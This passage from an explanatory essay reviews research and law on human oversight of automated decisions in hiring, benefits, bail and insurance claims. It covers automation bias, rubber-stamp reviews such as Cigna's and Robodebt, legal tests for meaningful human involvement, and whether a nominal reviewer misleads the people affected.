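An opt-out can be a real choice even if few people use it, though. Most applicants in the Philippine hiring experiment chose the AI interviewer, and convenience is a good reason to choose it. An opt-out may also reassure people who never use it. A council could test whether its opt-out is a real choice by offering some tenants, chosen at random, an official who decides as quickly as the software. If many more of them asked for the official than tenants with the ordinary opt-out did, the ordinary opt-out would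 be much less of a choice than it seemed.

### Does recourse replace a human or depend on one?

Wang and colleagues found no sign that people value an appeal less when a human already decides, as we would expect if an appeal could stand in for a human decision-maker. Offering an appeal raised the chance that job seekers would choose a system by 2.5 percentage points more when a human was involved than when AI decided alone, although this difference disappeared when the researchers measured changes in odds. The opt-out had the same effect either way. In the loan experiment, the benefit of an appeal also didn't depend on whether an employee had overseen the original decision.

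People seem to want both a human decision-maker and safeguards such as explanations, appeals and opt-outs, but an organisation can make up for a lack of one with more of the other. Job seekers valued a human decision (0.287) more than any one of these three safeguards alone, but less than all three together (0.413).

That is weaker support for automation than it seems, because recourse usually brings a human back in. In the hiring experiment, both the appeal and the opt-out led to a human. Martin and Waldman treat their review board as an appeal to a human, though they never specified in the cases who was on it. People who accept these systems may be willing to wait for a human, or to have to ask for one, but not to do without one.

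The loan experiment comes closest to testing an appeal without a human, because in some versions Kim's objection went back to the algorithm and no employee was involved at any stage. Yurrita and colleagues found that this appeal raised procedural fairness about as much as a new decision by a human did, but participants considered the human review more ethical, by 0.81 points on the seven-point scale. Having an employee oversee the original decision didn't make up for the difference. People apparently think that software can correct a mistake, but that anyone who objects should be able to reach a person.

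People can also need human help to appeal. Yurrita Semperena describes contesting a decision as cooperative work that depends on the officials and third parties people deal with. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026), participants valued human judgement because a human can interpret someone's circumstances. A tenant who can't tell which income figure the software used may need a welfare adviser to read the letter and an official to answer the phone. If the council cuts those officials' jobs when it buys the software, tenants will keep the same right to appeal, but fewer of them will manage to use it.

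## How much control do the human reviewers really exercise?

Most organisations that use AI to decide about people keep a human in the process. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which only 21% of companies rejected job applicants without human review. Reviewers are usually allowed to overrule the software, but many follow it when it is wrong, and those who do overrule it often replace a correct decision with a mistake.

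In an invented example, a council's software decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 100 of them wrong. An official reviews all 1,000 and overrides 60. Thirty of these overrides correct an error, and the other 30 turn a correct decision into a wrong one:

100 − 30 + 30 = 100

The council still makes 100 errors, 70 that the official missed and 30 that the official created. An auditor who saw only that the official had overridden 6% of decisions might think the review was working. The table compares this official with three other invented reviewers.

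| Reviewer | Overrides | Errors corrected | Errors created | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Overrides at random | 60 | 6 | 54 | 148 |
| Official in the example | 60 | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| More skilled official | 60 | 50 | 10 | 60 |

The official in the example has some skill. The software gets only one decision in ten wrong, so 60 random overrides would correct about six errors, and the official corrected five times as many. But when a decision is yes or no, review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right, which gets harder as the software improves. If the software made only 20 errors in 1,000 claims, a reviewer would have to be 25 times better than chance at picking out errors to break even.

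Counting errors also gives each one the same weight, however serious it is. If the official restored rent money to 30 tenants and slightly overpaid 30 others, most people would consider the review worthwhile.

### Reviewers who follow the AI

Wilson and colleagues tested how people screen job applicants with advice from a racially biased AI. Their 528 American participants, recruited online rather than from personnel departments, had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates had similar qualifications; two were White, and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified and was included to check whether participants were paying attention.

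People had to choose three candidates, so they usually picked more from one group than from the other. The table shows how often they favoured the White candidates for high-status jobs.

| AI advice | AI favoured White candidates | People favoured White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Unbiased | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Extreme bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
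| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Extreme bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

People treated the groups equally without the AI, but with it they reproduced its moderate biases almost exactly and resisted its extreme ones only a little. The researchers based the moderate bias towards White candidates on tests of real language models. Doubting the AI offered limited protection, since even people who rated its advice as poor often moved towards it.

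The candidates were about equally good, though, so people could follow the AI's advice without choosing someone worse. They may have used it to break ties, and might have resisted if the AI had rejected someone clearly better. Applicants still have reason to worry, because a shortlist often contains near-ties, and an employer that always breaks them in favour of the same group is discriminating.

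*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people judged defendants with the help of a supposed AI system. Wrong advice affected their judgements, particularly when they saw it before forming their own view. A council could therefore ask an official to assess the tenant's payslips before seeing the software's flag, though this would lose much of the time the software saves.

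Reviewers can also have selfish reasons to follow the AI. The economist Alex Albright studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright suggests that the recommendation shielded judges from some of the blame for mistakes, because they could point to the algorithm if a released defendant committed a crime.

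Political pressure can have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants as the vote approached. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rate at which released defendants missed court or were arrested barely changed. A council official who expects to be blamed for missing overpayments, but not for wrongly cutting off tenants, has a comparable reason to approve a recommendation to stop payments.

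### Reviewers who follow it selectively

Professionals don't always defer this much. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a game about repaying borrowed money, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

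Some professionals worked alone, while others got advice from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told those with an AI which one they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not make them more cautious, as they followed both AIs to the same extent, though neither very closely. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always taking the advice.

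This weak influence was still enough to reverse the direction of gender bias. Professionals working alone favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, while the generic AI turned it into a preference for men. The fair AI didn't reduce bias by nationality. The reviewers' own stated preferences affected their choices about equally in all three groups, so the fair AI didn't remove their prejudices, and the generic AI added its bias to them.

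The professionals may have deferred to the advice less than Wilson and colleagues' participants because they could also weigh differences in applicants' education, income and interview scores, and because they had money at stake themselves. In interviews afterwards, professionals said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override the advice. An employer therefore can't assume that a recruiter will object to biased advice if the company seems to accept it.

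In a 2023 study of Dutch public-sector decisions, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested two ways a reviewer might fail. The first is automation bias, a tendency to follow advice because a machine produced it. The second is selective adherence, which means following advice when it fits a stereotype. Participants made decisions about teachers after seeing a prediction of poor performance that conflicted with other evidence.

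In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 people, participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert. But in the second, they followed a negative prediction more readily if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from software or an expert. A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no such pattern. The researchers attribute this to the childcare benefits scandal. If they are right, reviewers can learn to avoid such selective adherence, though perhaps only after a national scandal.

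A reviewer who overrides wrong flags only for tenants who seem trustworthy can be worse for a minority tenant than one who approves every flag. The selective overrides turn a system that was equally inaccurate for everyone into a discriminatory one.

### Reviewers with nothing to add

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 participants in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how well American teenagers had done in a maths test. For each group of five teenagers, participants chose whether to get estimates from a statistical model or from another person. They knew that both were off by 15 to 20 percentile points on average. Some participants had to submit the estimates they received, while others could adjust them first.

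Participants preferred the model 66% of the time when they could not adjust its estimates, and 7 percentage points more often when they could. Being able to adjust the estimates also made them more confident in their predictions (48 out of 100, compared with 41). But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to change estimates with large errors than those with small ones, and when they did change the worst estimates, they changed them less.

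One possible explanation is that the model used only the nine facts about each teenager that participants saw in a profile, such as their favourite subject and family background. Its estimate would be furthest off when the profile was misleading, for example if a teenager with every apparent advantage did badly. The same profile would mislead the reviewer, who would see no reason to change the estimate.

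The same applies to an official who reviews a housing benefit claim using only the records the software used. If those records contain last year's income, the software's flag will look right. The official has little chance of finding the mistake without asking for information the software doesn't have, such as a current payslip, and the tenant is the person most likely to have it. Process control therefore affects the quality of the review as well as how the tenant feels about it.

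Explaining the AI to the reviewer may not solve this problem. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 Americans without legal expertise made parole decisions alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. Their accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions. The gap between their accuracy for Black and White prisoners averaged 27 points when they worked alone, 17 with AI advice, and 11 when the chart was added.

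Daish and colleagues conclude that the explanations made decisions fairer, but participants also made 8, 16 and 32 decisions in the three conditions. Chance produces larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. Someone who is right 60% of the time regardless of race would show average gaps of roughly 28, 20 and 14 points, respectively. The researchers had simulated this problem beforehand and judged it unimportant, but the observed improvement is about what chance alone would produce.

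### Judges who overrule risk scores

Courts provide the best evidence of what reviewers do when people's freedom is at stake. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases decided by 62 judges in a large American city. An algorithm scored each defendant and recommended release or detention, and judges could override it for any reason. The law required judges to release most defendants while minimising misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests).

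These judges used their own discretion, overriding about 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release someone and, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, 54% of its recommendations to detain.

Angelova and colleagues tested whether the overrides helped by comparing each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. Comparing misconduct rates alone would have been misleading, because a lenient judge releases riskier people and so sees more misconduct, even if the judge is good at telling who is dangerous.

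They also needed to know what detained defendants would have done if released, which nobody can observe. The court assigned cases almost at random among the judges on duty, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore use the behaviour of people released by lenient judges to estimate how similar people detained by strict judges would have behaved.

At the same release rate, the judges' choices led to 24 more cases of misconduct for every 1,000 people released than the algorithm's would have. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by overriding it at random.

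The result depends on those estimates for detained people, though it held up under several estimation methods. It also depends on evaluating judges by a single goal. That is reasonable here because the law gave them only one, but it would be unfair in sentencing, where a judge may also consider mercy or how much punishment someone deserves.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found signs of such other goals when courts introduced risk scores in sentencing. Judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, and the scores produced no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in imprisonment. But the scores did affect individual defendants. An earlier version of the study found that they led to longer sentences for people with higher scores and shorter sentences for people with lower scores.

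The bail judges also had little chance to learn anything from the defendant. Defendants formally had a hearing before a human judge, but the judge generally decided beforehand from a written report. The hearing took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked no questions.

### Cigna's doctors

Some reviewers have no time to look at a case. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of Cigna, a large American health insurer, based partly on internal documents. Cigna used a system called PXDX to check whether a patient's tests and treatments were among those the company considered acceptable for the diagnosis. If they were not, the system prepared a denial, and a company doctor signed it.

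Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. All those denials together therefore took

300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours

of doctors' time. One doctor denied about 60,000 claims in a single month. A former company doctor told ProPublica that they signed in batches without opening the patients' files.

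Cigna disputed the report, describing PXDX as a simple tool for speeding up payment of routine claims. It also pointed out that the reviews took place after treatment, so they didn't deny anyone care. But a patient could still have to pay the bill. The doctors had the authority to approve each claim and the training to judge it, but they lacked time and could not use that training on files they had not opened.

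### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how a process can fail even if staff handle individual cases as instructed. From 2015, the government compared what people on benefits had reported earning with their income in tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but tax records often covered the whole year. The scheme divided the annual figure evenly across the fortnights and treated the difference from reported earnings as undeclared income.

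Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits. Averaging that income over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 per fortnight, including the 13 in which they earned nothing, so an honest claimant appears to have hidden A$13,000.

Staff could previously get payslips from employers before raising a debt. Under Robodebt, the government expected claimants to disprove the calculation, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. If they couldn't, the averaged figure could stand. In a 2021 judgment approving a settlement, Australia's Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had recovered about A$751 million. A royal commission, a formal public inquiry, called the scheme "crude and cruel" in its 2023 report.

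Robodebt was far simpler than modern AI, but its failure is relevant to any hybrid decision. In the scheme's early manual stage, staff averaged incomes, and a careful official who checked the division would still have approved an unlawful debt. Because the mistake was in the rule, somebody needed the power to stop the scheme, not just to correct individual files.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several layers of oversight. Real-time oversight corrects individual outputs. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases and can lead to changes in the software or the process, while compliance oversight enforces legal duties. A decision letter to a tenant usually mentions at most the real-time reviewer, who may be the least able to fix a fault that affects thousands of people.

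### When reviewers do add value

About 10% of the bail judges beat the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. Their demographics and politics were similar to those of the other judges, and they weren't more experienced. They also overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants who seemed similar. The one clear difference in background was that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

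The stronger judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, drug use and what defendants could afford to pay, while the weaker judges gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted after hearing about another defendant's arrest for a serious violent crime while on release. They detained more low-risk people, with no detectable effect on misconduct.

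The number of overrides is therefore a poor measure of how good a reviewer is. In hiring, frequent overrides may even be a bad sign. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li in which managers who overrode the recommendations more often ended up with worse hires.

Evidence from child welfare is more encouraging. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. A technical fault sometimes made the county's software display the wrong risk score. Staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. They could not see the correct score, but they knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's records.

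In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Bogers (2026) compared gender bias on a real recruitment platform when recruiters searched for candidates manually, when AI matched candidates with jobs, and when recruiters and AI worked together. Bogers concludes that human oversight is important for reducing bias. This doesn't contradict Wilson and colleagues, whose participants were mostly not recruiters and had little information besides the CVs and the advice.

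Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, humans and AI working together did worse than whichever was better alone. The combination tended to do better when humans were stronger at the task than the AI, and worse when the AI was stronger. This makes sense if people need to be good at a task to tell when advice about it is wrong. As AI improves, more reviewers will oversee systems that are better at the task than they are.

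A reviewer who is worse than the AI on average could still help by intervening only in the right cases. The child welfare staff and the best judges seem to have done this because they had relevant information and knew how to interpret it. A housing official would do it by leaving the arithmetic to the software and spending the time on tenants who dispute the facts. Feedback also matters, but reviewers rarely get any. An official who wrongly stops a benefit may never learn of the mistake unless the tenant appeals. Even feedback may not be enough, since researchers report in *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* (The Parliament Magazine) that people in their experiment did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds.

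### What the law counts as human involvement

Some laws restrict decisions made without human involvement, so an organisation can avoid the restriction by showing that a human took part. Others require an organisation to provide human oversight. Under both kinds of law, someone has to decide how much a reviewer must do for the review to count as human involvement or oversight.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for some contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. Under guidelines that European regulators adopted in 2018, human review must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the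 decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

Courts have begun to treat decisions as automated when human reviewers add little. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court held that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part when the company shut several drivers out of its app for alleged fraud. Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, which argued that it only produced a score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan.

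The SCHUFA ruling makes it harder to pass off an automated decision as a human one by having a person sign it. If a contractor's software flags a tenant and the council nearly always stops the benefit, the flag may be the decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The court didn't set a threshold for drawing "strongly" on such flags, so it is unclear whether a council that overrides 6% of them does so.

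The EU's AI Act is of the second kind. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems, including many used for hiring and benefits, so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. The article also lists automation bias as something overseers should be aware of. *Better together* links these duties to fairness, since the anomalies overseers must be able to spot and respond to may include unfair results. Under Article 26, organisations using these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

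The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and benefits. The amended timetable determines when people can rely on Article 14.

The UK has moved away from the EU's wording. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing this involvement must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, and ministers can make more detailed rules. The Act also allows more automated decisions than before, provided people can comment on the decision, contest it and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

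California has the most specific test. Under its privacy regulations, a human counts as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the technology's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and businesses already using it for significant decisions, including hiring, must comply by 1 January 2027. Since January 2025, a separate Californian law has allowed only a doctor or another competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. Cigna's doctors would probably have had the right qualifications, so requiring qualifications does little to guarantee that reviewers exercise real control.

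Under the rules for New York City's hiring law, employers need a bias audit only if they rely on an automated score alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. An employer that says its recruiters give the score no more weight than the interview can avoid the audit, even if the recruiters follow the score almost every time.

| Rule | Authority | Competence | Time | Information |
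|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | Must be able to change the decision | Required | Not mentioned | All relevant data |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Must be able to override or stop the system | Required, with training | No minimum, but overseers need "support" | The system's limits and how to read its output |
| UK Act of 2025 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified, but profiling must be considered |
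| California privacy regulations | Must be able to change the decision | Must know how to interpret the output | Not mentioned | The output and other relevant information |
| New York City hiring rules | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested, only the weight of the score |

None of these rules sets a minimum time for a review, although lack of time was the most obvious failing at Cigna. A court could still infer from a 1.2-second review that nobody had considered the relevant data. But the tenant would need to know how long the official had spent on the file, which ordinary decision letters don't mention.

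The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, takes a more demanding view in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It defines effective oversight by its results, such as preventing harm and improving decisions. It warns that reviewers may lack real authority because they fear the consequences of overriding a system that turns out to be right. It advises organisations to treat a system as if it were deciding on its own when reviewers rely heavily on its recommendations. The paper is design guidance and explicitly not an interpretation of the law.

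By that standard, the official in the invented example fails, because the council makes just as many errors with the review as without it. Yet the official might pass the tests in the GDPR guidelines and in California, because they have authority, understand the output, read the file and sometimes change the decision. The legal tests mostly concern whether a human could have made a difference, so an organisation can meet them without checking whether the review reduced errors.

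### Should the law require a reviewer at all?

The legal scholar Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that they do more harm than good. In his view, people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, so oversight doesn't prevent bad decisions. But it makes governments more comfortable adopting unreliable software, and it lets agencies and developers blame the official at the end of the process when something goes wrong. Gaube and colleagues also warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

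Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for a given decision and show evidence that its staff can oversee the algorithm as proposed. The public could then review the agency's case before it went ahead. This process might have stopped Robodebt, since the problem with averaging was easy to find on paper.

Green's approach could delay software that makes fewer mistakes than unassisted officials do. If most bail judges do worse than the algorithm when they override it, insisting on proof that they can oversee it well might mean that they keep deciding cases and making the same errors. A reviewer may also be worth having even if the total number of errors stays the same, because abolishing an ineffective review could leave a tenant with nobody to send the payslip to.

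These are reasons to test how well a particular reviewer does, and a test need not be expensive. The researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine want the AI Act to require tests of human oversight. A council could run one by mixing 100 old claims whose correct outcome it knows, some with wrong flags, into an official's normal work. It would count how many wrong flags the official caught and how many correct ones they overturned, and make sure that no tenant's payments depended on the result. If the official did badly, the council could repeat the test with more time per file, or with the tenant's own evidence attached, to see which helped.

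## Can people tell real oversight from nominal oversight, and does it matter if they cannot?

A letter about a tenant's housing benefit has an official's name at the bottom. The tenant can't tell from the letter whether the official spent ten minutes or one second on the file, or how many of the software's mistakes the official caught last year. The tenant may therefore think the official had a lot of control or little, and the official may have overseen the decision well or badly, which gives four possible cases.

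| | Effective oversight | Little or no effective oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant believes a human was in control | Deserved confidence: an official checks the tenant's payslip, corrects an old income figure and signs the letter | False reassurance: an official signs the letter as one of two hundred that morning, without opening the file |
| Tenant believes software was in control | Hidden protection: the letter calls the decision automated, but officials rechecked every doubtful flag before it went out | Open automation: the letter calls the decision automated, and nobody looked at it |

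Falsely implying that a person checked a decision could be worse for tenants than open automation. Suppose the software wrongly stops 100 tenants' benefits. If tenants learn from the letters that nobody checked, perhaps 40 appeal and win, which leaves 60 mistakes. If the letters are signed instead, and 15 of those 40 decide that an appeal is pointless because somebody has already checked, 75 mistakes remain. Nobody seems to have measured how strongly a signature deters appeals, if it does at all.

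Protection that tenants can't see does them less harm, but it gives the council little incentive to review files carefully. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 files takes about 167 hours. Signing them at the 1.2 seconds per claim that Cigna's doctors averaged takes 20 minutes. If tenants can't tell the difference, the council pays for 167 hours of work and gets no more acceptance than it would from 20 minutes of signing.

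### Do people notice when oversight is nominal?

Evidence that people's beliefs about oversight differ from the actual oversight has to combine two kinds of research. Experiments on perceived fairness mostly describe a reviewer who doesn't exist, while studies of how well reviewers perform rarely ask the people affected by their decisions. Yurrita and colleagues' participants rated a process 1.25 points fairer because it included a civil servant, although no civil servant had done anything. That is normal for a vignette experiment, but it means a description is enough to raise perceived fairness.

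People do respond to the level of human oversight when it is described explicitly. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants rated decision-making as less fair when the official usually just followed the algorithm than when the official always analysed the case, but about as fair as when the official worked without software. So an agency can apparently admit to fairly light human involvement and still seem about as fair as it did before it had the software.

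No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have told people how often reviewers override the AI. Such an experiment would be easy to run. Some tenants could read that officials changed 2 of the last 1,000 decisions, and others that they changed 60. A third group could read that officials changed 60 and that 50 of those changes were right, since officials' changes may create as many errors as they correct.

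MacCoun describes Allan Lind and Kees van den Bos's fairness heuristic theory, which could explain why people rely on a signature. According to the theory, people who depend on an authority want to know whether it will treat them well. When they can't find out directly, they judge it by what they can see, such as whether it let them speak. In experiments, being allowed to speak mattered less to people who already knew whether the authority was trustworthy, or who knew what others had received. Not being allowed to speak also mattered less when nobody pointed it out.

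On this theory, a signature should matter most to a tenant who knows nothing about the council's record, and publishing the error rate should make the signature matter less. The job seekers in Wang and colleagues' experiment don't fit this prediction very well, because they knew each system's error rate and still gave great weight to having a human in charge. Perhaps they could learn from an error rate how often the system failed, but not whether the employer cared.

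### How little control is enough?

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) paid people to predict how well high-school students had done in a maths test. Participants could choose to use a statistical model's estimates, which they knew were off by 17.5 percentile points on average. In the first study, with 288 participants, 32% chose the model when they had to accept its estimates unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each estimate by up to 10 points.

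In a second study, with 816 people, the researchers varied how large these adjustments could be.

| Largest adjustment allowed | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 points | 68% |
| 5 points | 71% |
| 10 points | 71% |

Two points is only about a ninth of the model's average error, so people with this much control could do little to correct a bad estimate. They didn't use all of it, changing the estimates by 1.33 points on average. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control, but not necessarily more of it. In a third study, people who could adjust the model thought it performed better than people who couldn't adjust it did.

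The effect isn't limited to software, as people in a supplementary study also preferred another participant's forecasts if they could change them. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the main result with 280 people who predicted bicycle rentals. Charts explaining how the model worked made no significant difference, although the groups of 40 to 56 people were too small to rule out a modest one.

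These participants were choosing a tool for their own use, so they are more like the council's official than the tenant, and the findings apply most directly to reviewers. An official who can change a repayment by a few pounds may feel in charge of the software. Sele and Chugunova's participants similarly became more confident when they could adjust a model's estimates, even though their adjustments made the predictions worse. Nominal oversight could therefore reassure the official as well as the tenant.

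Still, being able to make small adjustments led people to use a model that predicted better than they did, so they earned larger bonuses than people who couldn't adjust it.

In *The Illusion of Control*, Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues gave people settings for a social media feed. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed didn't match what they had asked for, they often blamed themselves. A tenant whose appeal fails because nobody read it might likewise assume they had sent the wrong payslip.

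*Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) later found a much weaker effect. In the experiment, 762 American adults browsed a Twitter feed for a minute, some with a slider that supposedly filtered posts by popularity but actually showed a random selection. The original study had found that satisfaction rose by about one point on a seven-point scale. The later study estimated a rise of 0.13 points, with a 96% probability that it was below 0.45.

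The effect appeared only among people who used a slider, and fewer than a third did. Merely having one on the screen had no detectable benefit. This fits poorly with the finding that job seekers valued appeals they hadn't needed, but the stakes of a social media feed are low, and few people need protection from one. Placebo controls can please people even though they change nothing, but this evidence doesn't show that they reliably do.

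### More trust but less control

*Artificial Intelligence in Government*, by Alexander Wuttke, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr, reports an experiment that measured trust and perceived control separately. Its 1,198 British participants each read three short texts, one each about tax administration, welfare benefits and bail. Some texts described officials doing the work. Others described AI doing routine tasks efficiently, and some of these added a paragraph about one of three risks:

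- dependency, in which the government loses the human skills it would need to manage without the AI
- poor contestability, in which people can't fully challenge the AI's decisions
- poor assessability, in which people can't see how the AI reaches its decisions

Participants then rated statements from 1 to 7, including one that decisions affecting their lives are made by "anonymous forces beyond my control".

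Efficient AI raised trust in government by 0.50 points, from 3.21 to 3.71 (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 0.62). But it also raised people's sense of lost control by 0.36 points (0.24 to 0.48). When the text mentioned a risk, trust fell below its level for human officials, and that sense grew much stronger.

| What people read about | Feeling of losing control | Difference from human officials |
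|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 4.14 | – |
| Efficient AI | 4.50 | +0.36 |
| Efficient AI with poor contestability | 5.36 | +1.22 |
| Efficient AI with poor assessability | 5.43 | +1.29 |
| Efficient AI with dependency | 5.43 | +1.29 |

A council that surveyed its tenants after a successful launch could therefore see trust rise and miss that they felt less in control. Reading the paragraph about a risk added about 0.9 points to the sense of lost control, compared with 0.36 for replacing officials with efficient AI. After reading about a risk, 66% to 71% of people wanted the state to use less AI.

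Wuttke and colleagues call the danger "failure by success", in which early gains in efficiency encourage governments to use more AI until the public learns what it has given up. The forecast is plausible, but the experiment measured reactions to texts only once, so it couldn't follow opinion over time. None of the texts described the risks of relying on officials, such as backlogs or favouritism. Describing them might also have lowered trust, so some of the fall may be a reaction to bad news about government in general. The ratings also concerned the country as a whole, and a tenant could feel that Britain was losing control of its government and still be satisfied with how the council handled their own claim.

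### What happens when people find out?

In a 1979 experiment, Robert Folger and colleagues found that the voice effect can reverse. They let some people state their opinion before receiving an unfair share. Having had a voice made people more dissatisfied if they then learned that their peers also thought the share was unfair. Researchers call this the frustration effect. A tenant might feel it after learning on a housing forum that fifty neighbours had sent in payslips and received the same reply.

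People don't seem to get frustrated merely because they have no influence. The students in Lind, Kanfer and Earley's 1990 experiment valued giving their opinion even when it was too late to change the decision, but they knew it was too late, so nobody had misled them. A council that invites evidence before a decision implies that the evidence might affect it. If a tenant sends in a payslip and nobody reads it, the tenant has a grievance about that as well as about the money.

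Workplace researchers use the term pseudo voice for asking people's opinions without intending to consider them. Gerdien de Vries, Karen Jehn and Bart Terwel (2012) surveyed employees of a Dutch healthcare organisation. Those who believed their managers did this tended to speak up less, and speaking up less was associated with more conflict in their teams. The survey can't establish what caused what, since people in quarrelsome teams may also think worse of their managers. But if the same thing happens with public services, an agency that ignores what people tell it may stop hearing about its mistakes.

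Frustration effects appear to be rare compared with the ordinary benefits of having a voice, so people may not always recognize nominal oversight. MacCoun notes that fair procedures make people feel better so reliably that many scholars find it troubling. Most people receive one decision, never compare it with others, and have no way to discover that the reviewer was signing decisions in batches.

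Sometimes the public learns that oversight was nominal. For years, the Dutch tax authority accused parents of fraud over small mistakes in their claims for childcare benefits and demanded that they repay the whole allowance, which ruined many families financially. The authority also used software that scored applications for risk and counted a lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor. According to Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), an official reviewed the applications with the highest scores but was not told why the software had flagged them.

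Parents could also go to court, but the highest administrative court accepted the authority's harsh reading of the law until 2019. In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month. Human officials had reviewed the parents' files and judges had heard their appeals, but for years neither corrected the underlying rule.

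The effect on public trust is hard to isolate. Trust in the Dutch parliament fell sharply over the next two years, but in that time the country also argued at length over pandemic restrictions and took a record time to form a new government. National surveys can't separate these causes. They also mostly record the views of people who never received a repayment demand, so they can't show whether the parents trust the authorities again.

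### Does a human label mislead people?

The case against nominal oversight can hold even if nobody ever finds out. It goes roughly like this:

1. People accept a decision more readily if they believe that a human controlled it.
2. A human label, such as a signature or the words "reviewed by an officer", creates that belief whether or not the reviewer does anything useful.
3. In some organisations, the reviewer rarely corrects a mistake.
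4. Those organisations therefore gain acceptance from a false belief.
5. Acceptance that depends on a false belief about how an organisation decides doesn't make its decisions legitimate.
6. An organisation that knows this and keeps using the label is misleading people.

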